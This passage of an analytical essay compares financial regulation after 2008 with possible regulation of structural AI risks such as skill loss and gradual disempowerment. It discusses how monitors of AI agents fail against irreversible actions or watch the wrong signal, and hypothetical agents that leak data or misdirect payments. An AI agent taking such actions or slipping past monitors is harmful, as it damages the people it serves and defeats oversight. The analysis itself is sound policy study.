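Researchers would also have to recognise a case when it happened. Laeven and Valencia can argue about whether emergency lending of 4.5 percent is enough to count as a crisis, but a bank run or a nationalisation has a date, and nearly everyone agrees that it happened. Disempowerment might have no clear date. If researchers cannot agree on whether a country's citizens have lost their influence, they could keep counting zero cases even if it happens in many countries.

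For loss of skill, the lack of cases is therefore a difference of degree from finance, because experiments can supply cases. The same is probably true for the effects of a government no longer needing its citizens' taxes, though the evidence there is thin and will grow slowly. For disempowerment of a whole society, nobody can set a warning threshold the way the Basel Committee did, and more research on the substitutes would not change that. The builders of the buffer worked from a modest number of crises, which is poor evidence that regulators could set such a threshold with none.

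## How the tools were built after 2008 and how well they have worked

In the spring of 2009, American supervisors took about ten weeks to estimate what the country's 19 largest banks might lose, collecting much of the data as they went. Governments built several later tools in a similar order, adopting a rule first and getting better information afterwards. The hindsight argument is right about this order. But supervisors could build the tools quickly partly because they already had legal power over banks. It is less clear how well the tools have worked.

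### The stress test of 2009

By early 2009, investors doubted that the big American banks could survive their remaining losses, so three federal agencies tested all 19 at once. The Federal Reserve led the work. Its chairman at the time, Bernanke (2009), said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part.

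The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes a "what-if" exercise, not a forecast. Supervisors assumed a deeper and longer recession than most economists expected, and asked how much more capital each bank would need at the outset to come through 2009 and 2010 in reasonable shape. Each bank had to finish with Tier 1 capital, a broad measure that includes some preferred shares, above 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Common capital, which belongs to ordinary shareholders and absorbs losses first, had to be above 4 percent.

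In this scenario the 19 banks would lose $599 billion in two years. Their loans would lose 9.1 percent of their value, a larger share than American commercial banks had lost on their loans in any two years since 1920, including the 1930s.

Of the $599 billion in losses, the banks had already written off about $64 billion on loans they acquired in mergers, and supervisors expected earnings to absorb another $363 billion. By a rough calculation, that left $172 billion for capital to absorb. This would have reduced the banks' Tier 1 capital from $837 billion to about $665 billion, or 8.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, which is comfortably above 6 percent. But only $412 billion of the Tier 1 capital was common capital, and the same loss would have reduced it to about $240 billion, or 3.1 percent, which is below 4 percent.

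This calculation, which ignores taxes and dividends and treats the banks as one, puts them about $72 billion short of the 4 percent target. Supervisors found a larger shortfall of $185 billion, presumably in large part because one bank's spare capital cannot cover another's shortfall. Ten of the 19 banks were short. By the time the results came out in May, the ten had sold assets, restructured some of their capital and earned more than the scenario assumed, which reduced the shortfall to $75 billion.

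The supervisors told each bank how many dollars of capital it needed and encouraged it to raise that amount from private investors. New capital restores a bank's capital ratio without the asset sales that push down prices for other banks. Banks could still include asset sales in their plans, however.

### Collecting the data during the test

The Federal Reserve began requiring large banks to run stress tests in 1998, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by GAO, which audits the American government for Congress. But before 2009, most banks tested one portfolio at a time, such as commercial property, and never added up what a recession would do to the whole firm. At one bank, the finance and risk teams ran separate tests and did not discuss them with each other.

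Between 2006 and 2008, examiners found that banks' stress tests were too mild and too infrequent, and that senior managers were hardly involved. They did not press the banks to improve. Before the worst of the crisis, supervisors therefore had a tool, a rule requiring banks to use it, and evidence that banks were using it badly, but this made little difference. When they applied the 2009 scenario themselves, most of the 19 banks concluded that they needed no more capital, but supervisors disagreed with several of them.

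The supervisors began with rough guides to how much each type of loan might lose, such as 21 to 28 percent over two years for subprime first mortgages. They based these ranges on past losses and statistical models, but expected mortgage losses were far outside anything commercial banks had experienced. So they also asked each bank for details of its own loans, including who had borrowed, where, and in which year.

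GAO describes how supervisors filled other gaps. They sent banks templates that divided mortgages into much finer groups than the usual reports did, and used a database with individual records of most of the American mortgages that banks had turned into securities. They also set up a system in which banks could enter their securities and see how a fall in prices would affect those securities, and used it to analyse about 100,000 of them. Where the Federal Reserve had no model of its own, it sometimes bought one. Supervisors also told the banks to include off-balance-sheet commitments.

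The data were still incomplete. GAO wanted better data on unusual mortgages, banks' exposures to one another, and foreign currencies and commodities. Only banks with more than $100 billion of trading assets had to estimate their trading losses. In October 2009, a group of supervisors from seven countries also concluded that banks' information technology and internal controls still needed substantial work (OCC 2009).

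Still, gaps that had lasted for years took only weeks to fill. Most of the records already existed, and the banks had to hand them over. This is good evidence that much of the gap in what supervisors had before 2008 was a matter of degree, and that it was small once they decided to close it.

### How good the estimates were

GAO compared the test with actual losses in 2009. It halved the two-year guide rates to get a one-year figure, which assumes that losses arrive evenly over the two years. The table shows this comparison for the main types of loan, along with the losses supervisors estimated for 2009 and 2010 combined.

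| Type of loan | Estimated two-year loss ($ billion) | Guide rate for one year (%) | Actual loss rate in 2009 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First mortgages | 102.3 | 3.5–4.25 | 1.9 |
| Second mortgages | 83.2 | 6–8 | 4.4 |
| Loans to businesses | 60.1 | 2.5–4 | 2.5 |
| Commercial property | 53.0 | 4.5–6 | 2.3 |
| Credit cards | 82.4 | 9–10 | 10.1 |

Most losses were well below the guide rates, but supervisors had assumed a worse recession than they expected, so this does not show that they were too pessimistic. Credit card losses are more worrying because they were slightly higher than the bad scenario implied. The lender GMAC lost more in some categories in one year than supervisors had estimated for two. Errors of this size for individual firms are probably unavoidable when the data are new and the conditions have no close precedent.

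The test also had to persuade investors that the banks would survive, and it seems to have succeeded. Nine of the ten banks that needed capital raised it privately, and GMAC got it from the Treasury. Officials at banks, rating agencies and regulators told GAO that publishing the results had helped restore confidence.

But the Treasury had promised to provide capital to any of the banks that could not raise it. Investors who bought shares in a weak bank knew that the government would not let it run short of capital, even if the supervisors' estimates were wrong. It is hard to tell how much of the recovery in confidence came from the test and how much from this promise. The Treasury closed the programme in November 2009 without having invested anything through it, but the promise may still have reassured investors.

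Some banks thought the promise of public money was essential. They warned that if supervisors published bad results in ordinary times, without such a promise, depositors might run. This supports the objection that finance could manage with poor information because the Treasury could have covered losses that the supervisors had missed.

### Basel III and the missing statistics

According to Mehta, the post-crisis bank rules known as Basel III combined capital requirements, the countercyclical buffer, standard disclosures, plans for winding up a failed bank, and stricter requirements for banks whose failure would threaten the financial system.

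The Basel Committee set its rules before it had complete data. Borio, who helped estimate the rules' effect on the economy, recalls that it was hard to gather the necessary information about banks' current condition, and even harder to gather it about their past. In 2013, statistics covering large banks' worldwide balance sheets and income were still not readily available. A national supervisor might have good information about her own country's banks but know little about the foreign banks they dealt with.

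Some of the new rules were meant to produce the missing data. Basel III introduced minimum liquidity requirements, which are supposed to ensure that a bank can keep paying its debts when lenders become nervous. The BIS expected these rules to provide the first internationally comparable figures on banks' funding. Supervisors could then see whether several large banks depended on the same kind of lender.

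Banks could report when their debts fell due, but the liquidity rules also depended on whether lenders would renew those debts in a panic, which banks had no way of knowing. The BIS regards this, and how quickly a bank could sell its assets, as hard to measure because both depend on market sentiment at the time. Regulators therefore had to make assumptions about both and write them into the rules.

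The stricter requirements for the largest banks raised a similar problem. Data on who has lent to whom help supervisors decide which banks are most dangerous to the others, but these data were patchy. Borio thinks they are only "nice to have" for preventing crises. In his view, banks get into trouble together mainly because they own similar assets and borrow from similar lenders, and much less because one bank's failure causes another's. A supervisor can learn about similar assets from ordinary balance sheets.

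The same data become essential in the middle of a crisis. The insurer AIG had contracts covering more than $440 billion of debt against default, and an official deciding whether to rescue it needed to know who would lose money if it failed. Regulators needed less data to ask large banks to hold more capital, which they could do without knowing every loan between those banks.

Central banks managed one rescue without knowing its size beforehand. When foreign banks ran short of dollars after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, central banks set up swap lines, exchanging currencies with one another so that each could lend dollars to banks in its own country. A lender of last resort doesn't have to estimate years in advance how much banks will need, because it can offer to lend and see how much they borrow.

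### A rule that asks for two numbers

The leverage ratio is the clearest case of a rule designed to work when risks are poorly understood. It divides a bank's capital by its total assets, without adjusting for how risky those assets are.

Suppose a bank owns securities worth 100, and regulators wrongly think they are very safe. They count the securities as only 20 of risk-weighted assets, so a 6 percent capital requirement comes to 1.2. If they had understood the risk, they would have counted all 100 and required 6. A separate rule that capital must be at least 3 percent of total assets would require 3 either way. That is half of what the bank needs but much more than 1.2, and the rule helps even if regulators never discover their mistake.

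The leverage ratio is crude because it ignores how risky a bank's assets are. A bank that owns government bonds faces the same minimum as one that owns subprime mortgages, so a bank at the limit has some reason to swap safe assets for risky ones that pay more. Combining the ratio with the risk-weighted requirement reduces the problem, because that requirement rises as the bank takes more risk.

Even a simple leverage ratio can be hard to agree on, because accounting rules differ in how they measure assets. At the end of 2010, the five largest American banks reported almost $5.4 trillion of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). American rules let them subtract what they owed a trading partner from what it owed them, which reduced the total to less than 6 percent of that amount. International rules did not allow this. The BIS calculates that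 the banks' average leverage looked 80 percent higher with the gross figure. The ratio also left out credit lines and other promises that banks kept off their balance sheets, unless regulators changed what counted as an asset.

The leverage ratio therefore protects against bad estimates of risk, but not against leaving exposures out. Someone still has to decide what to count, and in banking this was mostly a dispute between accountants over items that everyone could identify.

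### What the crisis supplied

Borio calls crises windows of opportunity for collecting better data. In calm times, it is hard to justify the cost of new statistics on a danger that most people don't believe in. Banks worry about confidentiality, governments are reluctant to share data with each other, and officials disagree about which figures are worth having. The debt crises of developing countries in the early 1980s led to better figures on international lending. After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, governments disclosed more about their foreign currency reserves. After 2008, the G20 group of large economies listed many data gaps for statisticians to fill.

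This programme has helped, though less than its designers must have hoped. Danielsson and Uthemann report that officials now receive data on many derivatives trades and see more of the repo market, but agencies still do not share their data fully. A financial firm may also keep the copyright in the data it submits, and can then let officials use the data to check compliance but not to study the stability of the financial system.

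The law can also make it harder for regulators to collect data. A Federal Reserve governor wanted relief from the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which restricts how federal agencies collect information, so that the Federal Reserve could gather better data more easily. The gap in its data was small compared with the ones AI regulators face, but the Federal Reserve still had trouble closing it, even after a major crisis.

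In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of the main financial regulators meet, and a research office to supply it with data and analysis. The act also turned the emergency stress test into an annual one with published results. The Council may collect information from regulators and recommend new rules. It may also vote to place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, which requires a two-thirds majority that includes the chair. The Council did not publish its first rules and guidance on how to choose these companies until April 2012.

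Laws made in response to a crisis may regulate the wrong thing, because legislators act while the public is angry and the causes are still in dispute. If calm times make reform difficult, they also make it difficult to repeal a bad law. A legislature that waited for the evidence might do better.

The objection is strongest against detailed rules that are hard to change, and weaker against a law that sets up a council and a research office, which can learn. The stress test also answers it fairly well, since supervisors acted in a hurry and much of what they learned came from acting. If the legislature had waited, people might also have lost interest. Still, leaving the details to officials does not guarantee that the rules improve as knowledge does. The Council replaced its guidance in 2019 and again in 2023, and in 2026 it proposed a version that restores much of the 2019 guidance. Mehta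 cites this as evidence that even mature arrangements depend on political cycles.

### What supervisors could already order

The supervisors ran the 2009 test with powers they had before the Dodd-Frank Act. They could already examine banks, and they gave each bank that needed capital 30 days to submit a plan for approval and about six months to carry it out. A new agency without such powers would have had to ask for them first.

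In August 2026, two of the three agencies that ran the test narrowed the grounds on which their examiners may act. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) summarises the rule, which takes effect in November. Examiners may issue a formal warning (a "matter requiring attention") only if a bank's imprudent conduct could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or if the bank has broken a relevant law. They may still point out lesser weaknesses, but the bank doesn't have to correct them.

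Suppose an examiner in 2006 had found that a bank had never tested how a recession would affect the whole firm. The bank was profitable and house prices were close to their peak. Under the new rule, she would have had to argue from objective facts that this gap could cause material harm, at a time when most of her colleagues saw little danger. The rule might make it harder to act on a risk before it becomes visible.

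But examiners in 2006 had more freedom than this and still did not insist. Supporters of the rule could say that spending less time on minor procedures will give examiners more time for large risks. Legal power made it possible to build tools despite ignorance, but someone also had to be willing to use that power.

### How much a decade without a crisis proves

The most direct way to judge the reforms would be to count crises before and after them. Danielsson and Uthemann put the frequency of systemic crises in a typical rich country at one year in 43. If the chance is the same every year and the reforms did nothing, a country would have about a 79 percent chance of getting through ten years without a crisis. If the reforms had halved the risk, that chance would be about 89 percent.

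Someone who initially put the probability that the reforms halved the risk of a crisis at 50 percent should raise it to only about 53 percent after seeing one country go ten years without a crisis. Looking at twenty countries would help a great deal if their crises were independent, but many of the crises in rich countries began together in 2007 and 2008. Learning much from the number of crises alone could take most of a century.

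Individual banks fail more often than the financial system as a whole, but their failures don't directly show whether the reforms prevent systemic crises. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both failed in 2023, so the reforms did not make large banks safe from failure. Neither failure became a crisis on the scale of 2008, perhaps because other banks had more capital or because governments stepped in quickly. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

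The case for higher capital depends less on such counts. A loss of 6 units wipes out a bank with 5 units of capital but not one with 8, whatever caused the loss. The reforms that made banks fund themselves with more of their owners' money therefore almost certainly made each bank better able to absorb losses. How much safer they made the financial system depends on what else changed, such as whether the borrowing moved elsewhere.

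Stress tests have weaker support. Borio doubts that tests of whole financial systems can reveal a danger building up in good times, however much data they use, and fears that they "risk lulling policymakers into a false sense of security". The success of the 2009 test does not refute him, because by then everybody knew that mortgages were losing money, and regulators only had to estimate how much and where. In an annual test during a boom, they have to imagine losses that nobody has seen yet. A rating agency and one of the banks told GAO that people tend to choose milder assumptions when the economy is doing well, which is when a severe test would be most useful.

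The American stress test is also changing. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes the results steadier but slower to reflect changes in estimated losses. If a bank's estimated loss rose from 2 percent of its assets to 4 percent, the average would be 3 percent in the first year.

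In 2009, some participants complained that they could not see how the Federal Reserve got from its assumptions to its results. Inviting comments addresses that complaint, and outsiders may now find mistakes in the models. But banks will also study the models, and may buy assets that the models wrongly treat as safe. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Securities firms reacted to regulation in a similar way after 1990, when they switched from the kind of debt that regulators were watching to repos.

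### Lenders that are not banks

The reformers used their new powers least outside the banks. In 2011 the BIS wanted better national statistics because regulators could not reach many non-bank firms directly. In the United States, the Council was given the power to place such firms under supervision, but it has designated none for over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, and the last firm it had designated lost that status early in the first Trump administration.

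The Council's latest proposal, which the Federal Register (2026) published in March, would make designation harder. The Council would first try to address a risky activity wherever it takes place, turning to a single firm only if that failed. It would then have to conclude that the benefits of supervising the firm justified the costs, partly by estimating how likely the firm was to get into serious trouble. The firm would also have to threaten "severe damage" to the economy, whereas under the 2023 framework it was enough that events could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity. In July 2026 the Council was still working on the final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

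There is a reasonable case for starting with activities, because a type of lending can be dangerous even if it is spread across a hundred small firms, none of which matters alone. In some ways, this approach is more macroprudential than picking out firms. The cost-benefit test is harder to defend where information is poor. To estimate how likely a firm is to fail, the Council would want the detailed records that supervisors get once they supervise it. The Council can ask other regulators and the research office for data, but it will have the most trouble justifying further inquiry into the firms about which least is known.

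In 2009, supervisors used their authority over the banks to get the data, whereas under the proposal the Council would need a good deal of data before it could use its authority. If borrowing moves to lenders outside the banks, as Borio and Eichner et al. would expect, supervisors could see the banks more clearly but see less of the total risk.

The Council is also still revising what it looks for. It would drop "destabilizing activities" from its list of weaknesses because it considers the term unclear and the reasoning circular. It would also count excessive regulation as a possible threat to stability, because such regulation might hold back growth. Sixteen years after the Dodd-Frank Act, American regulators have not settled what threatens financial stability, although both the old and new definitions concern a financial system that works too badly to support the economy.

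The precedent therefore shows that governments can adopt tools before they have good data, and that some of these tools produce the data. How well a tool works in the meantime depends on how much officials need to know to use it. Extra capital absorbs losses that nobody predicted, so it can help even when officials know little about what will go wrong. A stress test requires someone to imagine the right disaster, and designation requires someone to find the right firm. In each case, officials also began with institutions they could identify and a kind of failure they wanted to prevent.

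## Differences that better data would not remove

Five differences between finance and AI might remain even if AI regulators had every record they could ask for, including developers' logs, firms' staffing figures, and the results of a test in which every ministry ran for a month without AI. Those regulators would know far more than bank supervisors knew in 2006. First, bank supervisors can measure losses and capital in the same unit. Second, a central bank can create money in a panic. Third, later income can make up for most financial losses. Fourth, credit booms end and reveal the damage. Fifth, nearly everyone agrees that a banking collapse is bad.

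### A common unit

Capital protects a bank because it is measured in the same unit as the bank's losses. An extra $3 of capital offsets a $3 loss, whether the loss came from mortgages or shares. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can play this role for AI agents, even inside one firm. In a single session, an agent might leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation. They think there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked record and a dollar, and that choosing one would only make a value judgement look like a technical constant. The safeguards can't substitute for each other either. For example, extra human reviewers can't undo an action that has already happened.

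Influence is even harder to add up. We can't calculate whether citizens have more influence than before if they can no longer strike effectively but gain a vote on ministry budgets. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert counted losses of more than $10,000 from "agency-eroding uses" of AI by 2025. A dollar figure like this can measure the cost of a bad decision, but not what people lose when they stop making decisions.

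Defenders of the financial precedent can reply that, even with money as a unit, bank regulators had to choose risk weights by convention, and banks gamed them. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) analysed banks' risk-weighted assets, and the Open Risk Manual describes a 2016 study of how the figures varied between banks that used their own models. Regulators eventually set a floor, and Mehta reports that under the latest Basel rules a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. A bank whose assets count as 100 under the standard method and 50 under its own model must use 72.5.

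AI regulators could also start with a crude index and improve it. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, combine the severity and frequency of several kinds of harm, using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of AI incidents. Democracy-related harms are among those that score highest. Nagaraj and Lee would replace a single number with a list of every combination of safeguards that makes a system acceptable. Mathematicians developed this method for markets where traders cannot freely exchange one asset for another.

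Later losses can show that a regulator gave mortgages too low a risk weight, but no later event would show that a regulator measuring people's influence had given strikes too low a weight relative to votes. An incident database would not help, because people could lose influence without any incident to record. Somebody would also still have to decide which combinations of influence are acceptable. We can therefore be fairly confident that the lack of a common unit for influence is a difference in kind. For narrower harms such as leaked data, it is probably a difference of degree, since courts and insurers already put prices on them.

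### A backstop

When lenders stop funding a sound bank, the central bank can replace them within hours because it can create the money the bank needs. If an AI system failed, nobody could produce thousands of experienced judges or claims handlers that quickly to take over its work.

However, a country could keep people in practice as a reserve. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated 100 people who could hand their tasks to an AI nearly as capable as a human expert. On a scale from 0 to 1, average skill settled at about 0.16 with no compulsory practice, 0.31 when people had to work without AI one day in five, and 0.53 when they had to do so two days in five. Park and colleagues emphasise that one day in five preserves 92 percent more skill than the baseline, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. They also point out that the American aviation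 regulator already recommends more manual flying when pilots' workload is low.

Such a reserve works more like bank capital than like a lender of last resort, because it has to exist before the emergency and be maintained at all times. People may also stop building it too early. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, which may be years before it does. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) models a related problem in shared knowledge. People who learn do all the work, but part of the benefit goes to the community, so they put in too little effort even before AI arrives. A government would probably have to require a reserve of skill, much as it requires banks to hold capital. Each occupation would need its own reserve, because skill in one, such as flying, can't replace skill in another,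 such as settling insurance claims.

Finance can be rescued instantly in a way that structural harms from AI almost certainly cannot, because no amount of data or experience would let anyone create skills as fast as a central bank creates money. For skills, this difference matters less than it seems, since a reserve of skills could partly replace a rescue. It is much less clear what a reserve of influence would consist of. Parliament could keep a legal right to switch off a ministry's AI, but that right would be effective only as long as officials obeyed parliament.

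### Reversibility

A buffer of money is useful because a later payment can make up for an earlier loss. Nagaraj and Lee point out that no payment can recall a stolen dataset. Financial crises also do permanent damage, for example to families who lose their homes, but banks can usually rebuild their capital and start lending again.

Whether people could regain influence is a separate question from whether they could lose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

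Park and colleagues offer a mechanism by which skills could become very hard to recover. Their model has two equations:

change in skill = α × (skill + ε) × (1 − skill) × (1 − delegation) − β × skill × delegation

change in delegation = γ × (K − skill) × (1 − delegation) × delegation + δ × delegation × (1 − delegation) × average delegation

In the first equation, people learn only on the tasks they still do themselves, at a rate set by α, and forget on the tasks they delegate, at a rate set by β. They learn slowly if they have little skill to build on, but the small number ε lets them relearn from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others delegate. The two processes reinforce each other, since delegating reduces skill and lower skill gives people more reason to delegate.

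In the simulation, average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 0.85.

The evidence for forgetting is better than the evidence for a threshold. Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17 percent lower on exams they took without it, and doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths, in relative terms, once they worked without it. Park and colleagues chose β in each field to reproduce one such figure, which isn't enough to show whether the equation has the right form. They say current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model. In the equations alone, a fully skilled population stays skilled for any K below 1. The collapse near K = 0.85 appears only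 when the simulation adds random fluctuations, which push some people into the range where forgetting and delegation reinforce each other.

The model also supports the claim of irreversible loss less strongly than the paper suggests. Park and colleagues variously give recovery times of 28 to 78 time units, about 2,000 time units, and "centuries". With the values behind the figure of 2,000, the first equation takes only about 92 time units to go from no skill to half of full skill, because people learn faster as they regain skill. That is under two years if a unit is a week and most of a century if it is a year. This assumes people stop using AI altogether, which they have little reason to do in the model while the AI is better than they are. That lack of incentive does more to keep them unskilled than the difficulty of relearning.

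Nagaraj and Lee reach a stronger conclusion about harms that nobody can undo. They imagine monitors that check an AI agent at intervals and intervene when something looks wrong. An irreversible event, such as a payment that nobody can recall, happens in an instant, so by the time a monitor detects it, it is too late. How often such events occur depends only on which actions the agent is able to take. The probability of at least one event over a period is

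1 − e^(−rate × time)

and the number of monitors does not appear in it. If the rate is 2 percent a year, the probability over ten years is about 18 percent, with one monitor or a thousand. Taking away half the agent's opportunities to do irreversible damage would reduce the rate to 1 percent and the probability to about 10 percent.

This conclusion rests mostly on the assumptions. If monitors cannot affect the rate, it follows almost directly that they cannot affect the probability. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this fairly openly, and add that monitoring becomes useful again if the action takes time to complete. They count a compulsory delay before a payment goes out as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do. They regard monitoring as decisive for harms that people can undo. Their numerical examples are illustrative.

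Gradual disempowerment would take years, so Nagaraj and Lee's result doesn't apply to it directly. Their condition for slow harms is more relevant. Monitoring works if people can notice the problem and respond before the system drifts out of bounds, but people who are losing influence may also respond more slowly each year. Monitors can also watch the wrong thing. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, every monitor counts how many files an agent deletes and none checks which files, so adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help. More surveys of how many firms use AI might have the same defect.

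Loss of skill is probably reversible, though slowly, so we can say with moderate confidence that this difference from finance is one of degree. Loss of influence might be a difference in kind. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst governments in history relied on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Past recoveries depended on that reliance, so they are less reassuring than they look. Confidence in this second judgment should be low, because nobody has shown that people could not regain influence in other ways.

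### Drift and pace

After a credit boom, borrowers default, banks lose money, and regulators learn which loans were bad. Growing delegation to AI might instead bring gains at every stage. For example, an insurer that gives more claims to AI pays its customers sooner and charges them less. *Who's in Charge?* describes a possible early stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone, even though the combined work fits human values less well. Output could keep growing throughout, as in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

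Reliable AI would make this harder to notice. In Park and colleagues' simulation, with K at 0.9, average skill settled at 0.13 if the AI never failed and at 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Failures force people to practise, and they would also show officials where people could no longer cope without AI. Governments could arrange such failures as drills, which would reveal lost skills but not lost influence.

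A bust might still occur in the gradual scenarios. Jedlička observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, and progress could stall. In one scenario he examines, AI wears down political and economic institutions until a collapse becomes more likely, and a collapse would be hard to miss. *Cognitive Commons* also models a visible failure, in which AI's answers get worse because people stop producing the knowledge it depends on. This happens only if people sharply cut their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs.

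Officials might also detect a gradual loss of control without waiting for a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose control in steps so small that they would notice only after giving up their authority. It suggests that long-running studies might reveal the trend earlier, once researchers have defined disempowerment more clearly.

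The pace of AI is a separate problem. Park and colleagues compared AI and human test scores and estimated that K rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4, an increase that would have crossed their threshold in one generation of models. A survey that began after GPT-4 would have had no data from before the crossing. They also treat K as fixed, and acknowledge that the threshold would keep moving if K rose. Still, test scores may overstate what AI can do at work, and institutions change more slowly than models. A government willing to pay could also collect reports monthly instead of yearly.

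Pace is therefore, with fairly high confidence, a difference of degree. The lack of a bust is a difference in kind if delegation brings gains throughout, because no one can tell from the accumulating gains when they stopped being worth the loss of influence. That condition is a guess about the future, so this conclusion is about as uncertain as the scenario.

### Agreement on the harm

Nobody wants their bank to collapse, but many people want to delegate work to AI, often for good reasons. When Park and colleagues extended their model to two skills, people who delegated one to AI and spent the time they saved on the other ended up slightly more capable overall. People lost both skills only when AI was good at both. *Who's in Charge?* also distinguishes disempowerment from deference. A patient who follows her doctor's advice defers to the doctor, but doing so may make her better able to live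 as she wants.

Even people who worry about disempowerment have several different harms in mind. The study of 272 experts says loss of agency could lead people to feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally enfeebled. Someone could be mentally enfeebled and still feel fine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but only as shorthand. It does not specify how that influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest, and it says that choosing which kinds of influence matter involves normative judgements.

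Finance had disputes like this too, about what came before a disaster rather than the disaster itself. Before 2008, many people welcomed a boom that let poorer families buy homes, and even those who later disagreed about what caused the collapse agreed that it was bad. Similarly, people who disagree about delegation to AI systems would nearly all object if those systems took so much land and energy that people could not feed themselves.

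Economists could work backwards from past financial collapses, but severe disempowerment has no past cases. People also disagree about whether the milder outcome, in which they would stay rich but decide very little, is a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss even if living standards held up. More data would not settle this disagreement, so we can be fairly confident that the milder outcome, though not the severe one, differs in kind from a financial collapse. That difference need not be permanent, because legislatures often set standards that citizens dispute, such as the voting age, and they could set one for influence over institutions.

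### Whether the five are independent

A country could define the harm in law as having occurred once its government can collect its revenue and enforce its orders for a year without the cooperation of most citizens. Some people would think this definition too narrow, but it would give officials something to measure.

If officials agreed on which harm to prevent, much of the unit problem would disappear. They could weight strikes, taxes and the loyalty of the police by how much each contributed to the government's need for cooperation. The weights would be rough, like risk weights in finance, but they would estimate a defined quantity, so exercises could show that some were wrong. The lack of a bust would also matter less, since officials could warn that the country was approaching the agreed harm even if everyone was getting richer. These two differences therefore depend largely on the lack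 of an agreed harm. AI would still change quickly, but officials would know which changes to follow.

Having the definition would not, however, produce trained judges or give citizens a way to regain influence once the government had stopped needing them. The lack of a backstop and the irreversibility of the harm depend on how long it takes to rebuild skills and institutions, and on who has the power to do it. These two problems overlap, because a quick and reliable rescue would make most of the harm reversible.

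The five differences overlap, so they amount to about two separate objections to the financial precedent, the lack of an agreed harm and the difficulty of recovery. Pace makes both worse. These two are also connected. If people could easily regain lost influence, a country would have less need to agree in advance on how much delegation is too much, because it could try it and change its mind. Otherwise, it would have to decide while its citizens still had enough influence to enforce the decision.

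## What the answer means for tractability, tool by tool

Spending on reporting and measurement should help where AI regulators lack only records. Where there is no agreed definition of the harm, someone has to define it first, or governments have to rely on rules that don't require measuring it. Of finance's tools, compulsory reporting and trial runs without AI look most worth paying for now. Ratios modelled on bank capital could protect skills but not influence, and a countercyclical buffer would probably miss a slow, steady decline.

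### What a measurement is worth

A measurement is useful only if it might change what somebody does. Suppose a government could spend $2 million on a survey to find out whether its hospitals would cope for a week without AI. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they would not, and that knowing this would let it prevent $50 million of harm, net of repair costs. The survey is then worth about $5 million, which is more than it costs.

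Suppose the government instead spends the $2 million tracking how much influence citizens have over its ministries, and the figure falls from 70 to 60. If ministers can't agree whether 60 is too low, the figure will probably have no effect, however accurate it is. The government might do better to pay lawyers and political scientists to draft a definition of the harm and ask the legislature to vote on it. If that worked, every later survey would be more useful.

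People who compare problems often assume diminishing returns, meaning that the first million dollars achieves more than the tenth. Structural AI risk may be an exception, since measuring influence is of little use until a country has a definition, when it becomes much more valuable. Early spending could therefore look like a failure even if it was well directed. It could also fail, because nobody knows how likely a legislature is to agree.

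80,000 Hours also guesses that research is the most useful contribution for now, since it considers the best interventions against gradual disempowerment unclear. It expects people in AI governance and policy to become important once the threat and the possible solutions are clearer. This is career advice, and it doesn't include an estimate of what the research would achieve. It applies better to loss of influence than to loss of skills, because a hospital doesn't need a theory of disempowerment to check whether its doctors can still read scans.

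### Mehta's index for AI laboratories

Mehta has worked out the most detailed version of bank-style rules for AI. He starts with the systems that developers use internally, because developers often deploy their most capable models there first, and product rules mostly apply only at release. His main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a system could do if it pursued the wrong aims:

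compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is roughly the number of arithmetic operations used to train the system. Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure the system against the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry, respectively.

In his worked example, a developer uses an AI agent for research. Its training took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The agent has many tools and a long memory but may not deploy code on its own, so Mehta sets its autonomy at 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other products, so he sets its reach at 0.15. The score is

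3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>

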